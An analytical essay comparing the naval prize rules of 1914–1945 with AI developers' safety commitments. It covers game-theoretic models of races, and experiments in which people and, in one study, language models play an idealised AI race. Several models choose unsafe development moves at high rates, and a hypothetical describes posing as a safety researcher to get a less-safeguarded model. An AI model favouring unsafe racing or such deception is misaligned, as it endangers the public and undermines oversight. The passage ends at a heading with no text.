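# When Complying with Safety Constraints Makes an AI Developer Exploitable by Rivals: Lessons from the Prize Rules, 1914–1945

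## What the prize rules required and what AI developers have promised

The prize rules, also called cruiser rules, governed how a warship could treat merchant ships under the law of naval war. A warship had to stop and search a merchant ship, and could sink it only after putting its passengers and crew in safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. The rules developed in the age of sail. In both world wars, navies abandoned them for unrestricted submarine warfare, the sinking of merchant ships without warning, partly because following the rules made a submarine vulnerable to its enemy. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made safety promises that raise a related worry that a developer that keeps its promises may give an advantage to one that doesn't.

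Suppose a German submarine commander sights a steamer in the autumn of 1914 and can't tell from a distance whether it is British or neutral, or what it carries. He could torpedo it while submerged, but the law requires him to surface, signal it to stop, find out what it is, and make sure the people aboard are safe before he harms it. Scientific American's *The Rules of War, 1916* reproduces a magazine cover from April of that year showing a surfaced submarine hailing a sailing ship, and remarks that a submarine in that position had given up stealth, its greatest advantage.

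### The duties step by step

The Institute of International Law's *Manual of the Laws of Naval War* (1913), a restatement by jurists and not a treaty, sets out the procedure in detail:

1. The warship hoists its flag and fires a blank charge as a summons. If the merchant ship keeps going, the warship fires a shot across her bow.
2. The merchant ship hoists her own flag and stops at once. The warship sends a boat, and an officer goes aboard with two or three men to examine the ship's papers. If the papers leave him suspicious, he may search the ship.
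3. If the ship is liable to capture, the officer seals her papers, closes her holds, lists the cargo and the people on board, and puts on a crew large enough to control her.
4. That prize crew takes her to a port of the captor or an ally, and a prize court decides whether the capture was good.

As an exception, the Institute allowed a captor to sink an enemy merchant ship, but only when the safety of his own ship or the success of his operation demanded it. He first had to move everyone on board to safety and take off the ship's papers, and he had to explain his reasons in a written report. The *Declaration concerning the Laws of Naval War* (1909), which delegates of the naval powers drew up in London, set nearly the same conditions for neutral ships and required a captor who couldn't prove the necessity to pay compensation. No government ratified the Declaration. The British jurist Higgins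 (1917) noted in *Defensively-Armed Merchant Ships and Submarine Warfare* that Germany nevertheless based its naval prize regulations, published on 3 August 1914, largely on the Declaration and the Hague Conventions. German commanders therefore began the war under regulations close to these rules.

A merchant ship could lose its protection by fleeing or fighting. If it ignored both the hail and the warning shot, the warship could fire into it, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The U.S. Understanding of the Laws of Naval Warfare*. The U.S. government read these exceptions narrowly. After a German submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, it insisted in its *Second U.S. Protest over the Sinking of the Lusitania* that only actual forcible resistance, or continued flight after an order to stop, had ever forfeited the lives of those on board.

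The Institute's manual permitted private ships to use force in their own defence, so an enemy merchant captain who resisted by opening fire on a warship broke no law. The only consequence was that his ship lost its immunity. Higgins defended this right at length on Britain's behalf against two German jurists who had denied it in 1913.

The rules of 1909 and 1913 required that people be "in safety" but did not specify whether a lifeboat would do. Under Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty, which five powers signed in 1930, a ship's boats did not count as a place of safety unless, in the existing sea and weather, land was close or another vessel was in a position to take people on board. George Grafton Wilson, who reprinted the article during the Second World War in *The Submarine and Place of Safety*, proposed that people should face no more risk to life after the sinking than they had faced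 on their own ship, though they could not claim equal comfort. An open boat far out in the Atlantic fails that test, and he thought the deck of a submarine would fail it too in nearly all cases. On this reading, a submarine in mid-ocean could lawfully stop an enemy freighter and then have no lawful way to sink her.

### What the rules cost a submarine, and what it gained by them

For a surface cruiser, these duties were mostly a nuisance. It had men to spare for a boarding party and a prize crew, and room below for survivors. Its guns and armour protected it against almost any weapon a trading ship carried, so it could lie alongside for an hour in reasonable safety.

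Before the war, Admiral John Fisher, a former head of the Royal Navy, warned the Cabinet that a submarine had no spare crew to man a captured ship and no space for prisoners, so "there is nothing a submarine can do except sink her capture", according to an unsigned blog post, *cruiser rule* (2012). According to the same post, Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, thought it inconceivable that a civilised power would do so. In *U.S. Protest over the Sinking of the Lusitania*, the first of the American *Lusitania* notes, the U.S. government instead treated the same limits as a reason not to use submarines against commerce at all, because they could not practically visit a ship or put a prize crew aboard her.

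Staying on the surface was also dangerous for a submarine. The Office of Naval Intelligence's *Data on Submarines* (1917), a confidential American handbook, attributed a submarine's power of defence to its ability to submerge, which hid it and shielded it from gunfire. Diving took between 30 seconds and 3 minutes. If a submarine was forced to stay up near a better-armed vessel, its destruction "would appear inevitable". A steamer might carry on with a shell hole above the waterline, but a submarine with a hole in its pressure hull could not safely dive. The handbook also passed on reports that the newest foreign boats were less vulnerable, with two inches of plating on the upper hull and three on the conning tower, enough to stop shells from guns of three inches or less.

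German submarines' guns also improved during the war. Karau (2023) writes in *Submarines and Submarine Warfare* that the early ones were so light that even a lightly armed merchant ship could outgun a submarine. A typical large boat of 1917 carried a 10.5 cm gun. The risk a commander took by surfacing therefore depended on his boat and on the steamer's guns, which he often couldn't see until he was close.

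Yet the rules also suited submarines in some ways. Karau puts the large boat of 1917 at seventeen knots on the surface and eight submerged, so a commander who surfaced could catch steamers that would have outrun him underwater. He could also sink them with his gun and save his torpedoes. The large boat carried twelve to sixteen torpedoes, the smaller coastal type ten, and the minelaying type only seven. A captain who fired one at every small freighter would soon have run out and had to return home. By the American handbook's estimate, an average patrol lasted two weeks and the overhaul afterwards took about as long, so each patrol used up about a month.

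Restraint also had political benefits, above all continued American neutrality. Karau describes how protests from Washington led Germany first to exempt passenger liners from attack and later to move its submarines to the Mediterranean, where few Americans sailed. When Berlin tightened its orders again in May 1916, it described the change, in words that reached US Secretary of State Robert Lansing, as "a further concession, adapting methods of submarine war to the interests of neutrals". So a commander who complied saved torpedoes but put his boat at risk, and part of the benefit went to his government.

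### What AI developers have promised

AI developers' promises concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as expert help with making a biological weapon, and what safeguards it then applies. The main safeguards are measures against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and security against theft of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

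Most frameworks center on if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic (2026) explained that, with the policy it first published in September 2023, it had wanted to make safeguards a requirement for training and launching new models. Such a promise can hurt the developer, because if tests show the capability before the safeguards are ready, it has to hold back the model or pause its training until they are.

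The commitments were voluntary at first. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risks.

Developers have found it harder than they expected to establish whether the condition that triggers their promise has been met. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A longer trial in a physical laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway in doubtful cases. A submarine commander knew whether he had surfaced, but a developer may not know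 whether it has reached the point at which its own promise binds it, and its rivals and the public will usually know less.

### Fixed and exploitable costs

Every rule of restraint burdens whoever follows it, but the size of the burden matters less here than who can change it. A fixed cost of compliance is the time, money or computing power that following a rule takes, whatever a rival does. An exploitable cost of compliance is one that a rival can raise, or profit from, by its own actions.

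A captain who put men aboard a captured ship had to do without them for the rest of his cruise. This loss was fixed, because the enemy could neither cause it nor add to it. The time a submarine spent on the surface beside a steamer was exploitable, because the enemy could arm the steamer. In AI, the filters that screen a model's questions and answers take money to build and computing power to run, and the amounts are the same whether or not a competitor has filters. A developer that holds back a finished model loses fairly little if its competitors are waiting too, but it may lose a great deal if one of them releases a similar model that month and signs up the customers.

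A fixed burden can still be so large that nobody can meet it, and a rule can then fail without any rival being involved. Anthropic introduced its current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on its own and at what it called reasonable cost, but it cited a judgement by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Fisher's point about prize crews and prisoners concerned a burden of this kind, and it would have held even if the enemy had never armed a merchant ship.

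The burden a rule imposes can also change from fixed to exploitable. The time a warship spent alongside a merchant ship was a nearly fixed burden as long as merchant ships were harmless to warships. The American legal scholar Robert Tucker, in a 1955 study summarised by the Naval History and Heritage Command, argued that merchant ships' old immunity could survive only if they remained harmless and stayed out of the military effort. Once they could sink the warship that stopped them, he thought it unreasonable to expect warships to go on exposing themselves. The written duty was the same, but the enemy had become better able to exploit it.

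A rival can gain from another party's restraint by overtaking that party, by making the restraint more burdensome, or by pretending to be something it is not. Overtaking requires no hostile act. One developer may carry on while another waits for its safeguards, perhaps without knowing that the other is waiting. Making restraint more burdensome is deliberate. Britain did this when it armed merchant ships, whatever its other aims. A hypothetical AI equivalent would be a company that knew a competitor had promised to pause over any credible report of danger and kept sending it reports.

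Posing means pretending to be something the rule protects, as the Q-ship did when it disguised a warship as a harmless merchant ship. Lawyers had seen the general danger before the war. The Institute's manual exempted coastal fishing boats from capture, and the same article forbade anyone to use them for military purposes under their peaceful appearance. A hypothetical AI case is an intruder who poses as an accredited safety researcher to get a version of a model with fewer safeguards. Unlike overtaking, posing gives the side that keeps the rule a reason to distrust everyone the rule was meant to protect.

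AI developers may not be in the submarine's position, because their safeguards mainly protect the public, which isn't competing with anyone. The prize rules protected the enemy's own shipping, so the side that benefited from German restraint could also arm the ships. And a developer that loses ground to a competitor loses customers or influence, not its crew. The question is which AI safety commitments put a developer at a disadvantage that a rival can exploit, and what could protect those commitments.

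The evidence on this is very uneven. Formal models show when rivals would keep a rule that puts them at a disadvantage, given assumptions about what they want and what they can see. Experiments and simulation games test such behaviour on real people, usually for small stakes. The naval record from 1914 to 1945 has the highest stakes, but it includes only two collapses of one rule, and Germany was the leading submarine power in both wars. Comparison with other wartime restraints, some of which held, helps avoid reading too much into those two collapses. The evidence on AI itself consists of developers' published policies and a short record, up to December 2026, of what they did when keeping a promise put them at a disadvantage.

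## Models of when rivals keep a costly rule

Game theorists usually study rules of this kind with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two sides each choose whether to cooperate, which here means keeping the rule, or defect. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each side gets the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, it gets the temptation T and the other gets the sucker's payoff S. The payoffs rank T > R > P > S. In a single round, each side therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

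### Patience, trust and the sucker's payoff

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because a side that defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. Suppose each side cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, a strategy called grim trigger. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a side gives to the next round relative to the present one. A side has a low δ if it is impatient or expects the contest to end soon.

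If both cooperate forever, each gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1−δ) in total. A side that defects gets T once and P in every round after that, which is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good if R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, this patience threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A side that cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one gains nothing by defecting first.

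The sucker's payoff, S, does not appear in the formula because the calculation assumes that the other side starts by cooperating, so a cooperator never meets a defector. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) sets T to 1 and P to 0, which shortens the condition to R + δ ≥ 1, again without S.

To bring S back in, suppose a side doesn't know whether its rival will follow grim trigger or defect from the start. Its total payoffs are then:

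| | Rival follows grim trigger | Rival always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Follow grim trigger | R/(1−δ) | S + δP/(1−δ) |
| Always defect | T + δP/(1−δ) | P/(1−δ) |

If the side thinks the two possibilities equally likely, it can simply add up each row and compare the sums. Following grim trigger is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T−R+P−S)/(T−S).

In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant choice is the one that does better when the rival is equally likely to make either choice. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) derived this stricter threshold from axioms about how players choose among equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own strategy. They reported that the threshold predicted behaviour well in the laboratory, and others have since tested it there.

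The risk-dominance threshold is 3/5 (0.6) when S = 0 and 8/10 (0.8) when S = −5. The patience threshold is 0.5 in both cases.

Suppose a side has δ = 0.7, which is comfortably patient enough by the ordinary test. If S = 0, it should cooperate as long as it thinks its rival is at least 27% likely to cooperate. If S = −5, that threshold rises to 69%. An enemy who makes restraint more dangerous lowers S in this way. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium, but moderate doubt is now enough to end it. Blonski and Spagnolo's *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* identifies a serious gap in the standard models of cartels and informal contracts, which leave out what a party gets when the other cheats. It finds that for many combinations of payoffs and patience, every cooperative equilibrium fails the risk-dominance test.

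Communication may help, depending on how convincing it is. In the model of *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), the sucker's payoff still raises the threshold unless communication removes all of the players' uncertainty about each other.

### One encounter at sea

Grim trigger requires each side to know what the other has done, but a submarine commander often didn't know what kind of ship he was looking at. The following model of a single encounter isolates that problem, using invented numbers for illustration.

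Let q be the chance that a steamer is dangerous, L the loss if the submarine surfaces beside a dangerous one, and B the benefit of complying with the prize rules over sinking the ship without warning. B includes the torpedo saved and the goodwill of neutrals. The commander surfaces only if the expected loss is no greater than the benefit:

qL ≤ B, or equivalently q ≤ B/L.

With L = 100 and B = 5, he surfaces as long as no more than 5% of steamers are dangerous. If 40 out of 1,000 steamers that look alike through a periscope are decoys, q is 4% and he warns every ship. If the enemy converts another 20, q rises to 6% and he warns none of them. The 940 honest ships have done nothing differently, but they lose their protection because he can't tell them from the decoys.

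The decoys stop working at the same point, since they can only shoot at a submarine that surfaces. Their owner would do best to keep q just below the limit. That would be hard in practice, because he doesn't know L or B, and because every gun added to an ordinary merchant ship also raises q. Commanders would also differ in their nerve and their boats, so warnings would gradually become rarer.

The limit can also move in the submarine's favour. Thicker plating that halved L would double the limit to 10%. A powerful neutral could raise it much further by threatening to enter the war over sinkings without warning, as the United States in effect did in 1916. If that raised B from 5 to 40, the limit would be 40%, and the enemy would have to make 400 of the 1,000 steamers dangerous before compliance stopped being the better choice. If honest ships had a mark that decoys couldn't copy, the commander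 could work out q separately for ships that carried it.

Much of B goes to the commander's government rather than to the commander, so a threat from the United States protects merchant ships only if the German government can get its commanders to act on it.

### Races in which safety costs speed

AI developers mostly fear that a rival will overtake them, and the formal models of AI competition are accordingly models of races. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built one that much later work extends. It has four assumptions:

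1. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1−s.
4. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1−e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

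A high μ means skill counts for more than cutting corners. A given level of safety lowers a team's score by the same amount whoever its rivals are, but this hurts the team only if a rival then overtakes it.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. With μ = 2 and maximal enmity (e = 1), two teams would both choose full safety, but five teams would each choose 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60%. Halving enmity lowers the risk with five teams to 20%.

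More information raises the risk of disaster here. For the two teams that were fully safe when neither knew its own or the other's capability, the model gives a 33% risk if each knows its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that whether openness is more dangerous than secrecy depends on how much luck there is in the race. In the 2013 model, the competitor with the highest score always wins. They let a weaker competitor win sometimes, and called a race decisive if a small lead makes victory very likely. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they are close. The second effect is larger in a highly decisive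 race, which makes openness more dangerous than secrecy, but openness is safer when the race is less decisive.

Whether openness about capabilities would help AI developers depends partly on how decisive the race between them is. Nobody has measured this, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it is difficult to quantify. They expect a race to be decisive when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as successive frontier models seem to be.

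Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force, and the United States, which couldn't check, thought itself far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4 and had learned that its estimates were wrong. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration of Soviet capability in a close race, but it also made the Americans speed up. These examples make the model's mechanisms plausible but don't test it, because they were chosen as illustrations.

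More safety research can backfire too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge of a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

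In Stafford and colleagues' low-enmity example (e = 0.3), one state starts ahead of the other. If deploying the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster, both states always deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the state that is behind waits. Above 20%, the leader can wait as well. Research that cut the danger of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the chance that the race ends in disaster, because the states would stop holding back. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and they find it even though they assume that the states always settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available. Cuts below 16% would reduce the chance of disaster again.

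In the same model, a neck-and-neck race is the most dangerous kind when enmity is moderate. But if losing would be very harmful and even a crude version of the technology has a good chance of winning, the race is more dangerous when one state is behind, because that state deploys early. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, the state that is behind runs an 11% chance of disaster with each attempt. If it caught up, it would get the same performance at a risk of 1%.

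The number of competing companies also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total is split among more firms, they put a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, even though each firm expects building AGI to leave it worse off.

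### If everyone fears the same catastrophe

The main objection to treating AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma is that a developer that causes a global catastrophe suffers from it too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is better modelled as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or an assurance game. In this game, each side prefers mutual restraint to racing alone (R > T), but if the other side is going to race, it would rather race too than hold back alone.

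Some heads of AI companies have talked as if this were their situation. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause on the assumption that all his competitors would stop as well, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both men risked little by saying this, so their statements are weak evidence of what either company would do.

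If R and P stay at 3 and 1, as in the earlier example, but T falls from 5 to 2 because a lone racer now risks destroying itself, the game becomes a stag hunt. Neither side gains by cheating a restrained rival, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium even in a single round, without patience or the threat of retaliation. Each side may still fear being the only one restrained, and the sucker's payoff, S, determines how much trust it needs. A side should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same when S = 0, or at least 86% likely when S = −5.

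*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out where one kind of game turns into the other. In its race, a player who develops safely gets 59 if the rival is also safe and 5.4 if the rival is not. An unsafe player gets 121.6 against a safe rival and 68 against an unsafe one, but only if no disaster happens. If players must be either safe or unsafe throughout, then:

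| Chance that unsafe play ends in disaster | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 51.5% | Both unsafe |
| 51.5% to 92.1% | Both safe, or both unsafe |
| Above 92.1% | Both safe |

The game is a stag hunt in the middle range of risk. In the lower part of that range, up to a risk of about 66%, a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe still does better by being unsafe. Above that, the player does better by being safe. The range's upper limit depends directly on the sucker's payoff, which is what a lone safe player gets. If that payoff were 20 instead of 5.4, unsafe play by both would stop being an equilibrium at a risk of about 71%.

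These risks are very high, but a race can become a stag hunt at much lower risk if the disaster is bad enough. In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and a state that wins the race has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. C measures how bad that loss of control is, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. The paper's formulas imply that, for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, racing is the only stable outcome if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

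Unequal states can end up in a situation that Roussel and colleagues call subversion. The leader is confident of winning and afraid of catastrophe, so it pauses, and the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. The risk of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter the laggard, which fears losing more. The paper's optimism depends heavily on how bad governments believe a loss of control would be. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

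*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy a system even though society loses from it. The model assumes that the two players are identical and that safety knowledge accumulates at a fixed rate, so neither player can speed it up by investing in it.

Both models leave out what happens when rivals can watch and answer each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate g, between zero and the firms' top speed of 1. When the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress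 lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on a summary measure of the hazard:

- Below (1−g)(α−β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1−g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms that start level with the safety threshold would each get about 0.40 per unit of initial profit by pacing together and 0.34 by racing. Neither firm can secure the better outcome alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never slows, so the firm gets slightly less than if it had raced from the start. The distance between the two limits is (1−g)β, so the more a rival's progress hurts a firm, the wider the range in which the result depends on what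 each firm expects of the other.

In this model, safety research favours pacing when it speeds up progress in safety, because the firms can then advance safely at nearly full speed and gain less by racing. It favours racing when it lowers the hazard at a given distance beyond the safety threshold, much as in Stafford and colleagues' model.

Information about what a rival is doing mostly helps, provided it arrives in time to respond. In the two models where openness was dangerous, competitors chose their safety level once and could not react. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can hide its internal models can build a lead before anyone responds. If the hazard is in the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay before others see a new model is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten that delay.

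*Racing to Ruin*, their earlier paper, is less reassuring about detection. In its model, a firm that stops development can't restart. If rivals learn of a stop too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster. Speeding up detection eventually removes that equilibrium, but it can make things worse first. When trust is middling, faster detection reduces what each firm loses by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and this can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. That equilibrium returns only when detection is fast enough.

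How far the objection holds also depends on the danger in question. Every developer would suffer if one of them lost control of a superintelligent system. If a customer used a model to make a poison, the victims would mostly be strangers to the company, so the temptation to skip a safeguard would be closer to the prisoner's dilemma. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into impatience, the danger that a developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. The contest is the part that rivals can exploit. Germany's choice at sea was also closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because sinking a liner without warning killed the people aboard and endangered Germany mainly through the possible response of neutral governments.

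## Experiments and simulation games on cooperation that can be exploited

Unlike the patience threshold, the risk-dominance threshold depends on the sucker's payoff. Economists have tested which threshold better predicts behaviour by paying people to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs.

### Lowering the sucker's payoff

The subjects, usually students, play in pairs for small sums. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability, which represents δ. When a game ends, the subjects change partners and start another, so they gain experience over the session.

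*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. The data include four versions of the game that differ only in the sucker's payoff. On the scale used earlier, where T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, all four have a patience threshold of 0.5. The continuation probability was 0.75, so mutual cooperation was an equilibrium in each. The last column gives the share of subjects who cooperated in the first round of their seventh game.

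| Sucker's payoff (S) | Risk-dominance threshold | Subjects | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 56 | 59% |
| 0 | 0.60 | 114 | 54% |
| −1 | 0.67 | 42 | 40% |
| −15 | 0.90 | 20 | 0% |

The patience threshold predicts no difference between these groups. The risk-dominance threshold exceeds 0.75 only at S = −15, so it predicts much less cooperation there, and nobody cooperated in that case. The smaller differences may mean little, because the data come from several laboratories with different instructions, and the 20 people in the last group all took part in one session.

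That session was part of the experiment in which Blonski and colleagues tested their own threshold on 200 subjects, using nine combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. Another pair of their treatments is a stronger test, because the two thresholds rank them in opposite orders. The continuation probability was again 0.75, and each treatment had 20 subjects. With T = 4.5 and S = −1.5, half the subjects cooperated in the first round of the seventh game. With T = 4 and S = −6, only 5% did, although there was less to gain by cheating.

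Dal Bó and Fréchette ran a larger experiment in 2011, with 266 subjects and six treatments. The temptation and the sucker's payoff changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In the two treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, an estimated 66% and 76% of subjects always defected. Where cooperation was risk-dominant, the estimates were 49%, 11% and 0%.

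In the pooled data, the sucker's payoff affected cooperation more as people gained experience. Lowering it by the difference between R and P (2 points on the scale above) reduced first-round cooperation by about 6 percentage points in the first game, 8 in the seventh and 14 in the fifteenth, though the last estimate is less certain.

Passing the stricter test didn't guarantee cooperation either. When Blonski and colleagues raised the continuation probability to 0.875 and kept T = 4 and S = −6, cooperation became risk-dominant, but only 30% of subjects cooperated. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it would be worthwhile even for someone who seriously doubts that the other player will cooperate.

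Those doubts carried over from one partner to the next. A subject whose last partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game by cooperating, usually with a different partner. Personality seemed to matter much less. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that risk aversion, altruism or patience affects cooperation in games where cooperation can be an equilibrium.

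Because the experimenters set the payoffs, these studies can show that a worse sucker's payoff causes people to stop cooperating, but not how large the effect would be for a navy or a company. Leaders of navies and companies have far more at stake, can talk to each other, and often don't know their own payoffs.

### When moves go wrong

In those experiments, players could see exactly what their partner had chosen. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber removed that certainty in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, using 384 subjects in six treatments. In most treatments, the computer switched each player's intended move to its opposite with a probability of one in eight. Both players saw the resulting moves, but neither could tell whether the other had meant to defect.

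Errors at this rate quickly end cooperation under grim trigger, in which a player never cooperates again after a single defection. When two players both mean to cooperate, the chance that at least one move goes wrong in a given round is 1 − (7/8)², or about 23%, so cooperation would last about four rounds on average. A player could instead wait for two defections in a row before retaliating. The chance that a partner who means to cooperate appears to defect in two given successive rounds is only 1 in 64.

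Many subjects seem to have grasped this. In the treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient: they didn't retaliate for the first defection. Many were also forgiving, and went back to cooperating after a punishment. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's summary of the estimates, lenient or forgiving strategies that began by cooperating made up 47% of play without errors and 74% with them, while unconditional cooperation, which never punishes, fell from 24% to 2%.

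FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt for the study, and it succeeded. It is less clear whether errors reduce cooperation overall. Fudenberg and colleagues did not find that errors lowered it, but in another experiment covered by the survey, with 166 subjects and a different kind of signal, cooperation and earnings fell as the signal became noisier.

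Researchers also dispute how people respond to a one-sided defection when there are no errors. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, proposed that they cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and otherwise choose at random. Dal Bó and Fréchette reject a later version of this argument, pointing out that five simple, non-random strategies exactly fit 84% of play in games of more than one round after the subjects' first four.

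If accidents can look like breaches, a promise to abandon a rule at the first apparent violation is likely to end the rule by accident. Waiting for a second violation reduces that risk, but a player who waits may receive the sucker's payoff twice. The worse that payoff is, the riskier it is to be lenient. A submarine commander who wrongly trusted a Q-ship might not survive the encounter. A developer can probably wait to find out whether a rival's missing safeguard was a mistake if waiting only loses it some customers.

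Laboratory conditions also favoured leniency. Players could pass off a deliberate defection as an error, but they knew how often real errors happened and couldn't make them more frequent. An enemy can make them more frequent by sending out more decoys.

### People and language models in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, whose payoffs appeared in the previous section, had pairs of people play the race online, each as a company. A safe move took a company one step forward, while an unsafe move took it one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won a prize of 100 points, but a winner who had made unsafe moves might lose everything. The probability of this loss rose with the share of the winner's moves that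 were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

The main analysis covers 338 participants. Both preregistered predictions failed. People acted no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. Unsafe moves were more common in the 10% treatment, which the researchers added later.

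The rival's last move did predict whether a participant would make an unsafe move. If the rival had just been unsafe, the odds that the participant would be unsafe next were about 2.4 times as high. This fits the idea that unsafe development spreads by imitation or self-defence, but the researchers looked for the pattern only after their predictions had failed. The result also depends on the method. For participants who had themselves just been safe, the odds were about 1.9 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival in the main model. In a model that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, they were about 1.3 times as high, which narrowly misses statistical significance.

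The evidence for the title's claim is weaker. Trailing participants were more likely to make an unsafe move if both players had just been safe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for their first move. The experiment also didn't vary how much a safe player could lose to an unsafe one, so it doesn't test whether reducing that loss would make people play more safely.

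In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. The share for humans was 56%, but individual people varied far more than different runs of the same model. For example, almost all of GPT-5-nano's races followed a few cautious patterns, while the human races included every pattern the researchers identified.

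These percentages don't show which models would behave more safely in a real race. Pham and colleagues tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Giving it the arithmetic for the current round raised its rate of unsafe moves from 52% to 61%, although the game was the same. The seven main models didn't go through this full test. Their results mainly show that one model can't stand in for another, or for people.

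### Intelligence Rising

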